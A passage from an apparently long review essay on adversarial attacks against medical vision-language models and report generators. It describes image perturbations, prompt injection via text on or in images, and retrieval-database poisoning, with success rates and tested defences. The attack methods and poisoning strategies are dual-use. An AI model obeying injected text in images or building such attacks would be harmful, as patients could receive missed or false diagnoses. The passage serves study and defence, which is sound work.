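Authority had a similar effect in exam questions. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a false sentence supporting one wrong answer to medical multiple-choice questions and tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the sentence turned 51.5% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, and 69.5% when it imitated a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. Showing the models a true statement for the right answer alongside false ones for all the others reduced the rate to 18.7%. An overcall in a physician's note benefits from both effects, because it has a trusted source and, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the rest of the record contained no mention of the condition that could rule it out.

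Its effect was still much smaller, partly because the tasks differ. The exam question puts the false claim next to the decision it affects. In a hospital record of up to 32,000 tokens, one hedged phrase is a small part of the patient's history, and the model can leave it out. The vignettes are more like the exam questions because they are short, which makes a fictional disease hard to ignore.

The vignettes also test a rarer kind of mistake. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies the first study by Omar's team as not mimicking real-world use because it intentionally misrepresents the case. Such tests have some practical value because misheard dictation can produce a nonsense term, but an unnecessary "cannot exclude" is a more common error. The overcall experiment is closer to practice in that respect, although its overcalls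 are synthetic and the study did not measure how often deployed documentation tools write them.

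## Attacks computed against report generators

In the experiments on clinical text so far, researchers chose the edits before running the model. A computed attack instead searches for the change that most damages a particular output, as the attacks on news summarisers did. Its results show a worst case and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary typing or dictation error would do the same harm. Report generators also take an image as input, and most attacks on them work mainly through the image.

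### Reports that omit or invent a nodule

Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, attacked models that write reports from chest CT scans. Almost any disturbance will make a model write a different report, but many of the differences are harmless, and a radiologist would discard a report that was incoherent or described the wrong body part. The researchers' threat model, Clinically Risky Adversarial Report Generation, therefore covers clinically realistic alterations that leave out a serious finding, such as a nodule or lesion, or describe one that is not there. An omission could lead to a missed diagnosis, and a false finding could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

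The attack alters both the CT scan and the accompanying text prompt to cause a specific change in the report. The researchers tested it on two state-of-the-art CT report generators with scans from RadGenome, a public chest CT dataset. It made the models omit real high-risk findings and report false ones. The researchers believe this is the first such demonstration against CT report generators.

Omitted findings are probably more dangerous than invented ones. If a scan shows a small nodule and the attacked model writes "No pulmonary nodules", nothing in the text prompts anyone to look again, because thousands of correct reports contain the same sentence. If the model invents a nodule, a doctor planning a biopsy would have to locate it on the scan first, and could then notice that it isn't there.

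A few successes are enough to show that a deliberate attacker can produce such reports, but they don't show that random noise in a scan or a careless prompt would have the same effect. When an attack changes both inputs at once, the effect of the text edits can be isolated only by running each part separately.

### MedFocusLeak: changing the finding from the background

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, did run the parts separately. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, tries to make a vision-language model give a wrong but believable account of a medical image without touching the part of the image that shows the disease. It has four stages:

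1. GPT-4 writes a false finding for the image. The type of scan stays the same, and the diagnosis changes.
2. The attack turns this text into a target image, which it adjusts until freely available image encoders (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers) represent it in the desired way. It also adjusts the wording, one token at a time, in a search related to HotFlip's gradient estimate.
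3. Segmentation software marks the diagnostic region. The attack then alters only the area outside it, so that the encoders represent parts of the scan like the target.
4. A further objective draws the model's attention from the diagnostic region to the altered background.

The last objective is a simple ratio. If A_fg is the total attention on the diagnostic region and A_bg the attention on the altered background, the attack minimises

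L = log(A_fg) − log(A_bg)

For example, if 70% of the attention is on a tumour and 30% on the background, L is 0.85. Reversing the shares changes L to −0.85. The tumour is still in the image, but it has less influence on the text.

The false findings can differ from the true ones by only a few words. In one case, the model's description of a skin lesion changed from a possible growth of pigment cells to a suspected malignant melanoma. In another, the model reported a brain MRI with a potential tumour as normal.

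The researchers tested the attack on six models they had not used to build it, with 1,000 images of six types from public collections. GPT-4 compared each model's description of the altered image with its description of the original. It gave a high score if the diagnosis had shifted plausibly and a low one if the description had switched to another type of scan. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, for the three radiological image types with complete results. The second column gives the range for five earlier attacks the researchers ran for comparison.

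| Model | Chest X-ray | Chest X-ray, five earlier attacks | MRI | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL (8 billion parameters) | 0.73 | 0.43–0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| QwenVL (7 billion) | 0.71 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.80 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.08–0.37 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.14–0.36 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.38 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

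This measure is an average of a judge's scores, though the researchers sometimes call it a success rate. So GPT-5's score of 0.46 could mean that 46% of the descriptions became completely wrong or that nearly all drifted somewhat. The ultrasound scores are weaker evidence because the published table labels those for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted" without explanation.

There is also no score for harmless changes, such as random noise of the same strength. For GPT-5, the weakest of the earlier attacks scored only 0.08 on chest X-rays, so ordinary variation probably explains little of the 0.46. For QwenVL, even the weakest attack scored 0.53. The experiment doesn't show whether all five attacks work well on that model or its descriptions change whenever anything in the image does.

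GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 resisted the attack better than the other three models. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step are inherently more resistant. That is possible, but the models also differ in other ways. The attack was built on variants of one family of image encoders, so it may transfer best to models with similar encoders.

### What the text contributed

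To separate the two parts of MedFocusLeak, the researchers ran it with only the image component and with only the text component.

| Version of the attack | QwenVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image component only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text component only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The text component contributed more to the attack's effect than the image component on all three models, and it accounted for almost all of the effect on MedVLM-R1. The experiment doesn't appear to have tested whether editing a few words in the prompt does more harm than altering pixels, because, according to the evaluation procedure, the model received the same prompt with the original and altered images. In the text-only version, the average similarity between the original and altered images was only 0.81, where 1 means identical, so the image must have changed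 there too. The false wording seems to have shaped the target that the altered scan imitates and reached the model through the pixels.

The MedFocusLeak paper is inconsistent about whether its attack changes text. Its threat model allows the attacker to change the prompt, and its conclusion describes changes to both image and text inputs. If the evaluation procedure is accurate, though, MedFocusLeak is an image attack with a text-based goal, and its results don't show how a report generator handles an edited reason for the scan or an edited earlier report. The attack by Irshad and colleagues is closer to a token edit because it changes the prompt itself.

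Removing the objective that redirects the model's attention also lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.55 on QwenVL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Attacks on the image alone

Two other studies altered only the image, which gives an idea of how much an attacker can do without editing the text.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a general attack on vision-language models and includes a medical case study. The attack takes roughly the opposite approach to MedFocusLeak, concentrating the changes on the parts of the image that a caption describes, because different models rely on those parts more consistently than on the background. In the case study, GPT-4.1 sorted 100 chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity (a hazy or white area), and wrote a short description of the findings. After the attack, it misdiagnosed 61% of them.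 In the published example, it correctly reported lung opacity on the original X-ray, but on the altered one it reported COVID-19 with high confidence and described ground-glass opacities that fit the new diagnosis.

The 61% is hard to interpret because the case study gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays. A model that guessed at random among four categories would be wrong 75% of the time. The categories also overlap, since the prompt defines lung opacity as any abnormal opacity and the other two diseases cause opacities. The model may therefore have made some of the errors even without the attack.

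The same paper's results on ordinary photographs suggest this. When GPT-4o sorted photographs into ten simple categories, such as cats and ships, it was wrong on 2.2% of the originals and 32% of the altered ones. The X-ray case used the same version of the attack on a different OpenAI model. X-rays could be easier to attack than photographs, but a high error rate on the original X-rays would also explain the gap.

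*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests attacks on two sizes of MedGemma and a small general model, Qwen3-VL. The models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images, including radiology, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The paper counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, and more than 40% of those answers became wrong.

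The attack worked better on colour images than when it could change only brightness. Most radiology images are greyscale, so it may work less well on radiology alone. Changing a multiple-choice answer is also easier than rewriting a report convincingly. Neither image-only study measured whether a full radiology report stayed believable after the attack, which is the central condition in Irshad and colleagues' definition.

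### Edited reports turned into X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, edited the content of radiology reports, as Paschali and colleagues did, but used the edited reports to make images. With a consultant radiologist's help, they reduced each chest X-ray report to a list of 17 clinical concepts, such as "mass", "effusion" and "enlarged heart". They then changed the list in one of two ways:

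- **Same-disease changes** swapped one sign of a disease for another. A report of pleural effusion might lose "fluid" and gain "meniscus sign", the curved upper edge that fluid forms on an X-ray.
- **Added-disease changes** kept the original disease and added signs of a second one, such as infection.

A program then removed the sentences about the deleted concepts and inserted sentences from other reports for the new ones. An image generator produced a new X-ray from the edited report, and seven image classifiers, none of which wrote reports, diagnosed it.

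Across the seven classifiers, the attack succeeded in 47% of the same-disease cases, 88% of the added-disease cases and 80% overall. These figures probably reflect the design of the test more than the effect of editing reports. In the added-disease cases, a classifier passed only if its top two choices out of six categories were the original and added diseases. Random guessing would pass one time in 15 and so fail 93% of the time, not much more often than the classifiers did.

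The generated images may also have been poor substitutes for real ones. The classifiers separated the diseases with scores of 0.65 to 0.85 on real X-rays but only 0.52 to 0.55 on generated ones, where 0.5 is chance. The same-disease changes often altered the diagnosis, though they shouldn't have. A fair control would be X-rays generated from the unedited reports, since any errors on those would come from the image generator.

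The setup also differs from the other attacks in what the correct report is. A CT scan altered by Irshad and colleagues still shows the original patient's nodule, so the report should not change. An X-ray generated by Rafferty and colleagues shows the findings in the edited report, so a model should describe the added disease. The method is better suited to testing how classifiers handle unusual combinations of signs than to measuring how token edits affect generated text.

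### What the attacker needs

Every attack here requires the ability to change the model's input. Zhang and colleagues list several places where someone could alter a scan, including the scanner, the hospital's image archive and the transfer to a cloud service. An attacker who also wants to change the prompt needs access to the software that sends the request, or to a document that the software copies into the prompt, such as the referral. Getting this access is considerably difficult, but an attacker with access to an image archive could alter many patients' scans.

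The attacks differ more in what they need to know about the model:

- **Nothing about the target model.** MedFocusLeak and the attack by Zhang and colleagues use publicly available encoders as stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues never query the model under attack while preparing an image. Rafferty and colleagues also make their images without consulting the classifiers.
- **The probabilities of the next token.** The query-based attack needs no access to the model's internals, but it must send repeated requests and read how likely the model considers each possible answer.

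Because of the second requirement, developers can defend a model simply by withholding the probabilities or watching for unusual patterns of requests. The researchers recommend such monitoring and conclude that keeping a model's internals secret is not enough. Withholding the probabilities would not protect against attacks prepared on stand-in models.

Newer models are not necessarily safer from these attacks. A strengthened version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues made GPT-4o write a wrong caption for 80% of ordinary photographs, and GPT-5.4, a much newer model, for 81.7%.

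### Whether a clinician would notice

Ghosh and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible and stealthy enough to deceive human experts, but their own ratings indicate that the changes were visible in many of the images. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, rated 30 cases per image type on a scale from 1 to 5. Image quality averaged 3.5, where 3 means noticeable changes in an image that is still interpretable and 5 means an image indistinguishable from the original. The harm done by the text averaged 3.9, where 3 is mildly misleading and 5 is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error.

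A radiologist at work might notice less than the interns did, since nobody would be asking about image quality and the radiologist would not have the original to compare. But a radiologist has more experience of what a normal scan looks like. Zhang and colleagues measured visibility only with automatic similarity scores on photographs, which are a poor guide to what a radiologist would see on an X-ray.

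An attack can also change the disease that the image shows. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes a 2019 study by Mirsky and colleagues in which software added nodules to lung CT scans or removed them. Three radiologists, spending about ten minutes on each scan, diagnosed 99% of those with added nodules as malignant and 94% of those with removed nodules as healthy. Rereading an altered scan doesn't help, because the scan itself is false. A report generator that described it accurately would be wrong about the patient, as would a summariser that followed an edited impression.

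Attacks that fool only the model leave the disease visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently can catch the error. That check is lost if the radiologist skims the scan after reading a confidently worded draft, or if the draft goes straight into another program that writes the impression. An altered image that looks normal can also change what a model retrieves. *Medusa* (2025) uses altered images to make a system fetch misleading documents.

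### Defences that the researchers tried

Most defences that researchers have tested against these attacks clean the image before the model receives it, because a small disturbance may destroy the attack's finely tuned pattern of pixels.

Ghosh and colleagues tested MedFocusLeak against added random noise and ComDefend, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. With defences in place, the attack scored about 0.51 on QwenVL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, against 0.75 and 0.68 across all image types without them. They present this as evidence that the attack survives, since it still did better than an older attack. For a hospital, the results are also evidence that a simple defence can remove roughly a third to a half of the effect.

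Zhang and colleagues tested four methods on photographs captioned by eight models. The table gives the average share of captions that the attack made wrong.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Reducing the number of colour levels | 42% |
| A network trained to remove adversarial changes | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 29% |
| Adding noise and restoring the image with an image generator | 26% |

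The best cleaning method left more than half of the attacks working. None of these tests used medical images, where a method that removes faint patterns may also remove faint findings. An image generator that restores a scan, for example, could smooth away a real nodule of a few millimetres. Tests should therefore measure how many true findings survive cleaning as well as how many attacks fail.

Adversarial training on altered images might work better. Zhang and colleagues consider it promising but did not try it because of the computation it requires. Image cleaning also does nothing about an altered prompt, so a defence against the attack by Irshad and colleagues would need to protect the text separately. Logging the text input can often reveal a text attack, according to the paper on the query-based attack. That is plausible if the computed edit is a string of odd tokens, but a log would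 not reveal that an attacker had replaced "right" with "left" in a prompt.

Developers could also look for such weaknesses before releasing a model. Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and Cerqueira (2025), in *Stress-Testing of Multimodal Models in Medical Image-Based Report Generation*, propose stress-testing report generators to reveal their shortcomings, but their two-page paper doesn't measure any model's resistance to attack. A useful stress test would count omitted and invented findings in whole reports, and include unaltered and randomly altered scans for comparison.

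## Misleading words in images and retrieved reports

Most of the computed attacks on report generators used pixel patterns that no person could read. Ordinary words can also mislead a model from outside the text that a clinician types or dictates. Someone can write them on the image, store them in the image file, or put them into other patients' reports that the software retrieves to help the model write. A clinician who checks only the prompt would not see these words.

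### Words on the image

Vision-language models can usually read text in the images they describe, which is often useful because X-rays carry side markers and ultrasound images carry measurements. But the model receives the words and the anatomy together and may give the words more weight. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* that these models frequently overlook critical visual signs in favour of text.

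Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether added words could make a model overlook a cancer. They used 18 images, each with a confirmed malignant tumour. Nine showed the liver on CT, MRI or ultrasound, and the rest were endoscopy images, microscope slides and photographs of melanomas. Four models from 2024 described each image using a template with a field for abnormalities. The researchers injected an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy, placing it in the typed prompt, in the image, or in a separate image sent just before. They ran 594 attacks in all.

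| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack success rate in this study is the rise in missed lesions, which was 67 points for GPT-4o, so it excludes lesions that a model would have missed anyway. The researchers counted an answer as harmless if the model mentioned that it was ignoring abnormalities as instructed. That is reasonable when a clinician reads the whole answer, but the remark could disappear if another program shortened the report.

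GPT-4o and Reka Core followed small or faint text about as often as large, clear text. The Claude models followed faint text much less. Claude 3 missed 69% of lesions when the text was clear and 14% when it was faint, and Claude 3.5 missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 was also the worst of the four at recognising organs, so it may have been unable to read the faint words. If so, a newer model with better vision would not have this protection. These rates are imprecise because there were few images.

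Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested how a single added word affected newer models. They used 52 dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin lesions), half showing harmless moles and half invasive melanomas. In April 2026 they submitted the images to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 through the public web interfaces and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant. They submitted each image three times in each of four versions: unaltered, with the word in small letters in a corner, with the word in the file's metadata (information stored with the picture), and with both.

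On the unaltered images, the models were right 58% to 62% of the time. With the added word, accuracy fell to 0% in seven of the nine combinations of model and version, and to 0.6% and 1.9% in the other two. Putting the word in the metadata, where a person looking at the picture would not see it, worked as well as putting it in the corner.

Accuracy could fall to 0% in this experiment only because the attacker knew the correct diagnosis of every lesion and always wrote the opposite. If an attacker without this knowledge wrote "benign" on every image and the models copied it, they would miss all 26 melanomas. Their accuracy would still be 50%, not far below normal, because half of the lesions were benign. Even without an attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas but had an accuracy of 58%, because it recognised every harmless mole. The number of missed cancers is therefore a better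 measure of harm here than accuracy.

The models were also only slightly better than chance to begin with, and a model that extracts little information from an image may rely more on a label. Better performance reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on surgical video. Three of them recognised the bleeding in all ten clips that showed it. When a caption falsely stated that there was no bleeding, these three answered correctly 77%, 57% and 42% of the time.

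Adding the word to the dermoscopy images barely changed the models' average accuracy on the seven other items they had to estimate, such as the patient's age and the site of the lesion (45.9% before, 44.3% after). Their average stated confidence did not fall either. On unaltered images, a model gave inconsistent answers across the three runs for 15% to 25% of the lesions. With the added word, it did so for at most 2%. Repeating a question is a common way to check how far to trust an answer, but here it would have made the wrong answers look more reliable than the right ones.

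*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on radiology images. Ten models had to decide whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and the analysis covers 27,000 model calls. The researchers added either a visible false radiology report or text too faint for human reviewers to notice, and also tested a defensive prompt. The table gives medians for the ten models.

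| Input | Scans without a tumour that the model called positive | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 41% | – |
| Visible report | 100% | 97% |
| Hidden text | 84% | 57% |
| Hidden text, defensive prompt | 67% | 44% |

With the visible report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain. Hidden text had a smaller effect, lowering median accuracy from 69% to 43%, which is worse than guessing if about half of the scans showed a tumour. None of the models was approved or validated for clinical diagnosis, and their high error rate on unaltered scans suggests they were poor at the task, which probably made them easier to mislead, as with the skin lesions.

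None of these attacks requires knowledge of the model's internals, only a chance to alter the image or its file before the model receives it. Besides tampering during a transfer, Clusmann and colleagues point to scans that arrive on disc from outside providers and to malicious browser extensions. Güler and colleagues note that misleading text can also arrive by accident, for example as a diagnosis left on a screenshot of a teaching case, an annotation added when a hospital archive exports an image, or a descriptive file name. Accidental labels will often be correct, so they should do less harm than labels chosen to be wrong, though a model that copies a correct label may seem more skilled than it is.

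### Defensive prompts

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Clusmann and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder to behave ethically as a medical system, a second copy of the same model that checked the image for malicious content and reviewed the first answer, and both measures together. None of these measures helped Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5, the ethical reminder lowered the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. Claude 3.5 missed 17% of lesions without any attack, so the reminder may have removed most of the attack's effect on that model.

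The second copy will often repeat the first one's mistake because it receives the same image with the same words and has the same weaknesses. A different model, or a reviewer who can consult other records, would be a more independent check.

In the brain MRI study, the defensive prompt raised median accuracy under hidden text from 43% to 56%, recovering about half of the drop from the original 69%. Three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan. Akbasli and colleagues conclude that prompts alone do not protect well enough, and they recommend handling text in images separately, recording where images come from and requiring a person to verify the result.

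Warnings probably work poorly partly because the model reads them in the same input as the misleading text, which may look just as official. A warning against hidden instructions may also fail when the added text is only a label, such as "benign" in the corner of an image, because a model, like a doctor, could take the label for an earlier examiner's conclusion. Güler and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown whether a prompt would have helped against their one-word labels.

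Telling a model to reason step by step gave mixed results. In the bleeding test, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. When the video carried a false caption, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered that of o4-mini from 50% to 37%. The false caption also caused errors in intermediate steps, such as judging flow, so a reader who checked the reasoning would find that it supported the wrong verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text on the video did not match the scene. This is the most useful response, but a system that accepts only "benign" or "malignant" cannot record it.

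### How retrieved reports reach the model

Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation to make the model's output more accurate. When the task is to write a radiology report, the database usually holds earlier images and reports from other patients. A typical system works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the new scan into a vector.
2. The retriever compares this vector with the stored vector of every entry in the database.
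3. It selects the entry or the few entries with the highest similarity.
4. The software adds the selected reports to the prompt, and the model writes a report from the scan and the added text.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the new scan is (0.80, 0.60), a stored normal report is (0.60, 0.80) and a stored pneumonia report is (1, 0). The scan's similarity is 0.96 to the normal report and 0.80 to the pneumonia report, so the model receives the normal one. If someone alters the scan so that its vector becomes (0.96, 0.28), the similarities become 0.80 and 0.96, and the model receives the pneumonia report.

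The formula measures resemblance and does not account for whether a stored report is correct. An attacker can exploit this by altering the new scan so that it matches the wrong reports, or by adding false reports that match many scans. A misleading retrieved report differs from an unsupported diagnosis in the patient's own record because it describes another patient. A retrieved report should only suggest wording and likely findings, which the model can still check against the new scan.

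### Scans that fetch the wrong reports

Words on an image can affect retrieval as well as the model that writes the answer. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions into cancer and non-cancer by fetching five similar cases from a reference collection and passing them to a vision-language model. The researchers added faint text naming the wrong diagnosis to 344 test photographs. Harmless text of the same size and position did not noticeably steer the search, so the meaning of the words mattered.

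Without retrieval, the added words lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancers and the accuracy on non-cancers) from 74% to 38%. With retrieval, they lowered it from 77% to 25%. Retrieving similar cases made the system slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs but considerably less accurate on altered ones, because the cases then seemed to confirm the false label.

When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, the words stayed large enough for the encoder to read, and the fetched cases and the model's answer were both wrong in 55% of the photographs. When the system searched with the whole photograph, which it first had to shrink, both were wrong in 35%. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers always agree, so software that looks for disagreement between the search results and the model cannot detect these cases.

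Paul and colleagues also tested software that detects writing in images. It caught 83% of the altered photographs at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. This is the best result among the defences against words in images, but the software would be harder to use in radiology because genuine scans contain writing far more often than photographs of skin do. A hospital would have to separate legitimate markers from false statements, or cover up all writing, including the side marker.

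*Medusa* achieves a similar effect by altering pixels instead of words. The researchers took 100 chest X-rays that their system had classified as normal and altered them so that the retriever would fetch pneumonia reports. The system fetched five reports for each X-ray from a database of 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones. An LLM judge decided whether the generated report described pneumonia. The judge matched the majority view of three annotators with medical expertise on 96.6% of 500 reports. The table gives the share of reports from the medical model LLaVA-Med that falsely described pneumonia, for three retrievers.

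| Retriever | Weakest alteration | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 66% | 93% |
| MONET | 14% | 63% | 87% |

The choice of retriever clearly matters, at least for small alterations. At the weakest setting, two older attacks also succeeded in 95% to 96% of cases against PMC-CLIP but in only 4% against MONET. PMC-CLIP may therefore fetch the wrong reports after almost any alteration, which could be tested with random noise. The database probably helped the attack too, because half of its reports described pneumonia, a much larger share than in an ordinary hospital archive.

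The attacker must be able to change the X-ray and know roughly what kind of retrieval the system uses. The researchers prepared the images using other, publicly available models, so the attack requires no access to the system's internals or its database. The attack can work even if every report in the database is correct, so checking the reports would not reveal it.

The researchers tested defences that clean the image before the search. Between 43% and 57% of attacks still succeeded with LLaVA-Med, and between 39% and 51% with the general model LLaVA. The most effective method restored the X-ray with an image generator. They did not break these results down by retriever, so it is hard to tell how much protection each method gave.

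### Altered reports in the database

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, left the new scan alone and added false entries to the database. Their attack, M3Att, inserts few enough to make up less than 1% of it. Each entry pairs an image with a report that GPT-5 has rewritten. Slight changes to the image make it resemble many typical images in the database, so that it matches scans the attacker has never seen. The rewriting takes three forms:

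- **Severity.** A serious finding becomes milder, as when "massive" becomes "moderate", or a normal one becomes suspicious.
- **Diagnosis.** The report names a different disease that looks similar and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in place of viral pneumonia.
- **Recommendation.** An urgent scan becomes a follow-up in six months, or the report adds that cancer cannot be ruled out.

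Many of these are token edits like those Paschali and colleagues made in radiology impressions, except that the edited text belongs to another patient's report.

Five models wrote chest X-ray reports, using one retrieved report for each. Several LLM judges scored the results for factual consistency. The table gives the scores in per cent for two public collections, IU X-Ray and MIMIC-CXR. The retriever was the same for the unaltered and altered databases.

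| Model | IU X-Ray: no retrieval | Unaltered database | Altered database | MIMIC-CXR: no retrieval | Unaltered database | Altered database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 79 | 74 | 19 | 31 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 85 | 82 | 33 | 55 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 86 | 80 | 17 | 41 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 76 | 73 | 12 | 29 | 24 |
| LLaVA-Med | 20 | 85 | 68 | 7 | 20 | 17 |

The attack lowered factual consistency by 2 to 6 points, except for LLaVA-Med on IU X-Ray, which lost 16. Completeness scores fell by 2 to 7 points. Every model still did better with the altered database than with no retrieval, so a hospital that monitored only average quality might not notice the attack.

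The average effect is mild because the attack affects only the scans for which the system retrieves a false entry. In a separate test on IU X-Ray with another retriever, a false entry ranked first for 33% of scans and in the top five for 76%. For scans where a false entry ranked first, the four general models scored between 56% and 69% on IU X-Ray, and LLaVA-Med scored 3%. All five models scored between 74% and 85% with an unaltered database. The comparison is rough because the higher range covers all scans and averages several retrievers, but it reflects the risk to an affected patient better than the overall scores do.

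A system that retrieves five reports would encounter false entries more often, but it would also receive some genuine reports each time, which might outweigh the false one. The experiments on report quality used a single retrieved report, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

### Why ambiguous edits might survive

Yang and colleagues argue that a model often rejects or corrects a report with a blatant error, because the error conflicts with its medical knowledge. For example, a report describing a broken thigh bone would clearly not match a chest X-ray. Ambiguous edits avoid this conflict. Viral pneumonia and pulmonary oedema can both make the lungs look hazy, and radiologists can reasonably disagree about whether a finding is moderate or severe. In such cases the model may not strongly favour either conclusion, and a retrieved report can change which one it gives, just as a small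 rewording can change the output when two continuations are almost equally probable.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments only partly support it. Performance clearly recovered when the researchers restored the original reports but kept the altered images, so the edited text does contribute to the harm. However, they did not compare ambiguous edits with blatant medical errors. Their comparison attack, LIAR, inserts words optimised to match many scans, without trying to make them clinically plausible. For scans where the false entry ranked first, LIAR lowered every model's IU X-Ray scores almost as much as M3Att did, with differences within 4 points. Much of the damage may therefore come from losing a useful report, whatever replaces it.

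Models also fail to correct many blatant errors, such as the fictional diseases in the clinical vignettes. Ambiguous edits may help an attacker more by getting past people and filters than by getting past the model.

### Larger alterations to the database

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, altered a much larger part of the database, 15% or 35% of the entries. Their framework, MedThreatRAG, changes the text (mainly by reversing negations), the images, or both so that they contradict each other. They scored answers to questions about chest X-rays, not full reports. The table gives LLaVA-Med's F1 scores, which combine the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives that it found.

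| Database | IU X-Ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 |
| Unaltered | 79.0 | 91.5 |
| 35% of entries with altered text | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| 35% with altered images | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| 35% with contradictory text and images | 51.4 | 74.9 |

At this level of alteration, the model usually scored higher without retrieval. Altering 15% of the text had less effect on LLaVA-Med, whose score fell to 60.4 on IU X-Ray and rose slightly to 92.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The loss on IU X-Ray shows how much reversed negations can matter, but an attacker who controls a third of a hospital's database could do many other kinds of damage. The results provide little evidence about attacks that have to stay unnoticed.

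### Access to the database and filters

Both database attacks require a way to add entries. Zuo and colleagues assume that the database accepts regular updates from users or automated feeds, and that the attacker can add entries this way. M3Att also requires a sample of the kind of material in the database, which an attacker might collect by using the system. To prepare the images, the attacker needs either access to the internals of the retriever's encoder or the ability to query it many times. Neither attack requires access to the model that writes the text, and M3Att does not require knowing which scans users will submit.

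Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on IU X-Ray. The filters looked for unusual clusters of images or texts, improbable wording, poor matches between an image and its report, or suspiciously high or low similarity scores. A false entry ranked first for 33% of scans without a filter and for 25% to 33% with one. The filter that compared each image with its report reduced the share of scans with a false entry among the top five from 76% to 58%, but the share stayed above 70% with every other filter. This is to be expected when the edits change so little. A report of a moderate effusion is fluent and ordinary, and it matches an image of a massive effusion nearly as well as the correct report does.

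People also did poorly when the researchers mixed altered reports into a set of 200 texts and asked two doctoral students in medicine to find them. The students' average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 texts were false and 0.09 when two were. The lower score partly reflects how rare the false texts were, since a reader who found one of the two but also flagged 20 genuine texts would score 0.09. The students also judged the texts without the images, which made the task harder than it would be in a hospital.

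Zuo and colleagues recommend checking new text against medical reference sources, rejecting entries whose image and report contradict each other, keeping signed records of who added each entry, and letting clinicians veto retrieved material. They tested none of these measures. Signed records do not depend on spotting the edit, and they would let a hospital remove everything from a compromised source. They would not stop an attacker who adds entries through an authorised account, which Zuo and colleagues' scenario allows.

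## Errors in real reports and deployed systems

Researchers made every edit in the experiments described so far, but similar changes occur by accident in ordinary reports. Most radiologists in the United States dictate their reports. Speech-recognition software sometimes transcribes the dictation incorrectly, and some of these errors remain in the signed text.

### Error rates in signed reports

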